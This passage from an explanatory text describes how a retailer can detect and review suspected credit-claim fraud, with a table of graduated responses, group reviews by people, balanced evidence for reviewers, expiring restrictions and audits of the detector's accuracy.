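| The total has risen and nobody knows why | Lower the hourly limit and audit a sample of claims | A credit may arrive later |
| Many claims are similar, but the accounts have no links | Check a relevant record before each grant | Perhaps one extra question |
| Several accounts share a rare detail | Apply one customer's quota to the whole group | None, unless the group has many valid claims |
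| Linked accounts make claims that records contradict | Hold new credits until a person has reviewed the group | A delay of a day or two |
| A reviewer confirms that the claims are false | Refuse further discretionary credits and explain how to appeal | Serious, if the reviewer is wrong |

Software can apply the first three responses automatically because they are mild and easy to reverse, but a person should decide whether somebody has cheated. Reviewing linked accounts as a group keeps the workload manageable. At ten minutes each, 430 separate reviews would take about 72 hours, while five people with forty accounts each might need only five longer reviews.

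The reviewer should see evidence against the suspicion as well as for it, because a suspicion score and the ten worst messages alone would make almost any group look guilty. Delivery records, the number of valid earlier claims and possible innocent reasons for the shared details give a fairer picture.

During a review, the ledger can withhold approval without giving the support agent a reason. The agent can tell the customer that a colleague has to check the claim, but it should never accuse them of fraud.

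Restrictions should expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless a reviewer renews them. Otherwise an ambiguous complaint could count against a customer for years, much as old examples caused false alarms in Brown and colleagues' monitor. If the reviewer clears a group, the retailer should pay the credits it withheld and record the innocent explanation, so that the same shared address doesn't trigger another alarm.

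The reviews also show how well the detector works. If reviewers clear 70 of every 100 people it flags, the retailer should raise the threshold or find better evidence. The retailer should also have someone review a few random groups the detector did not flag, because the flagged ones alone can't show how much it misses.
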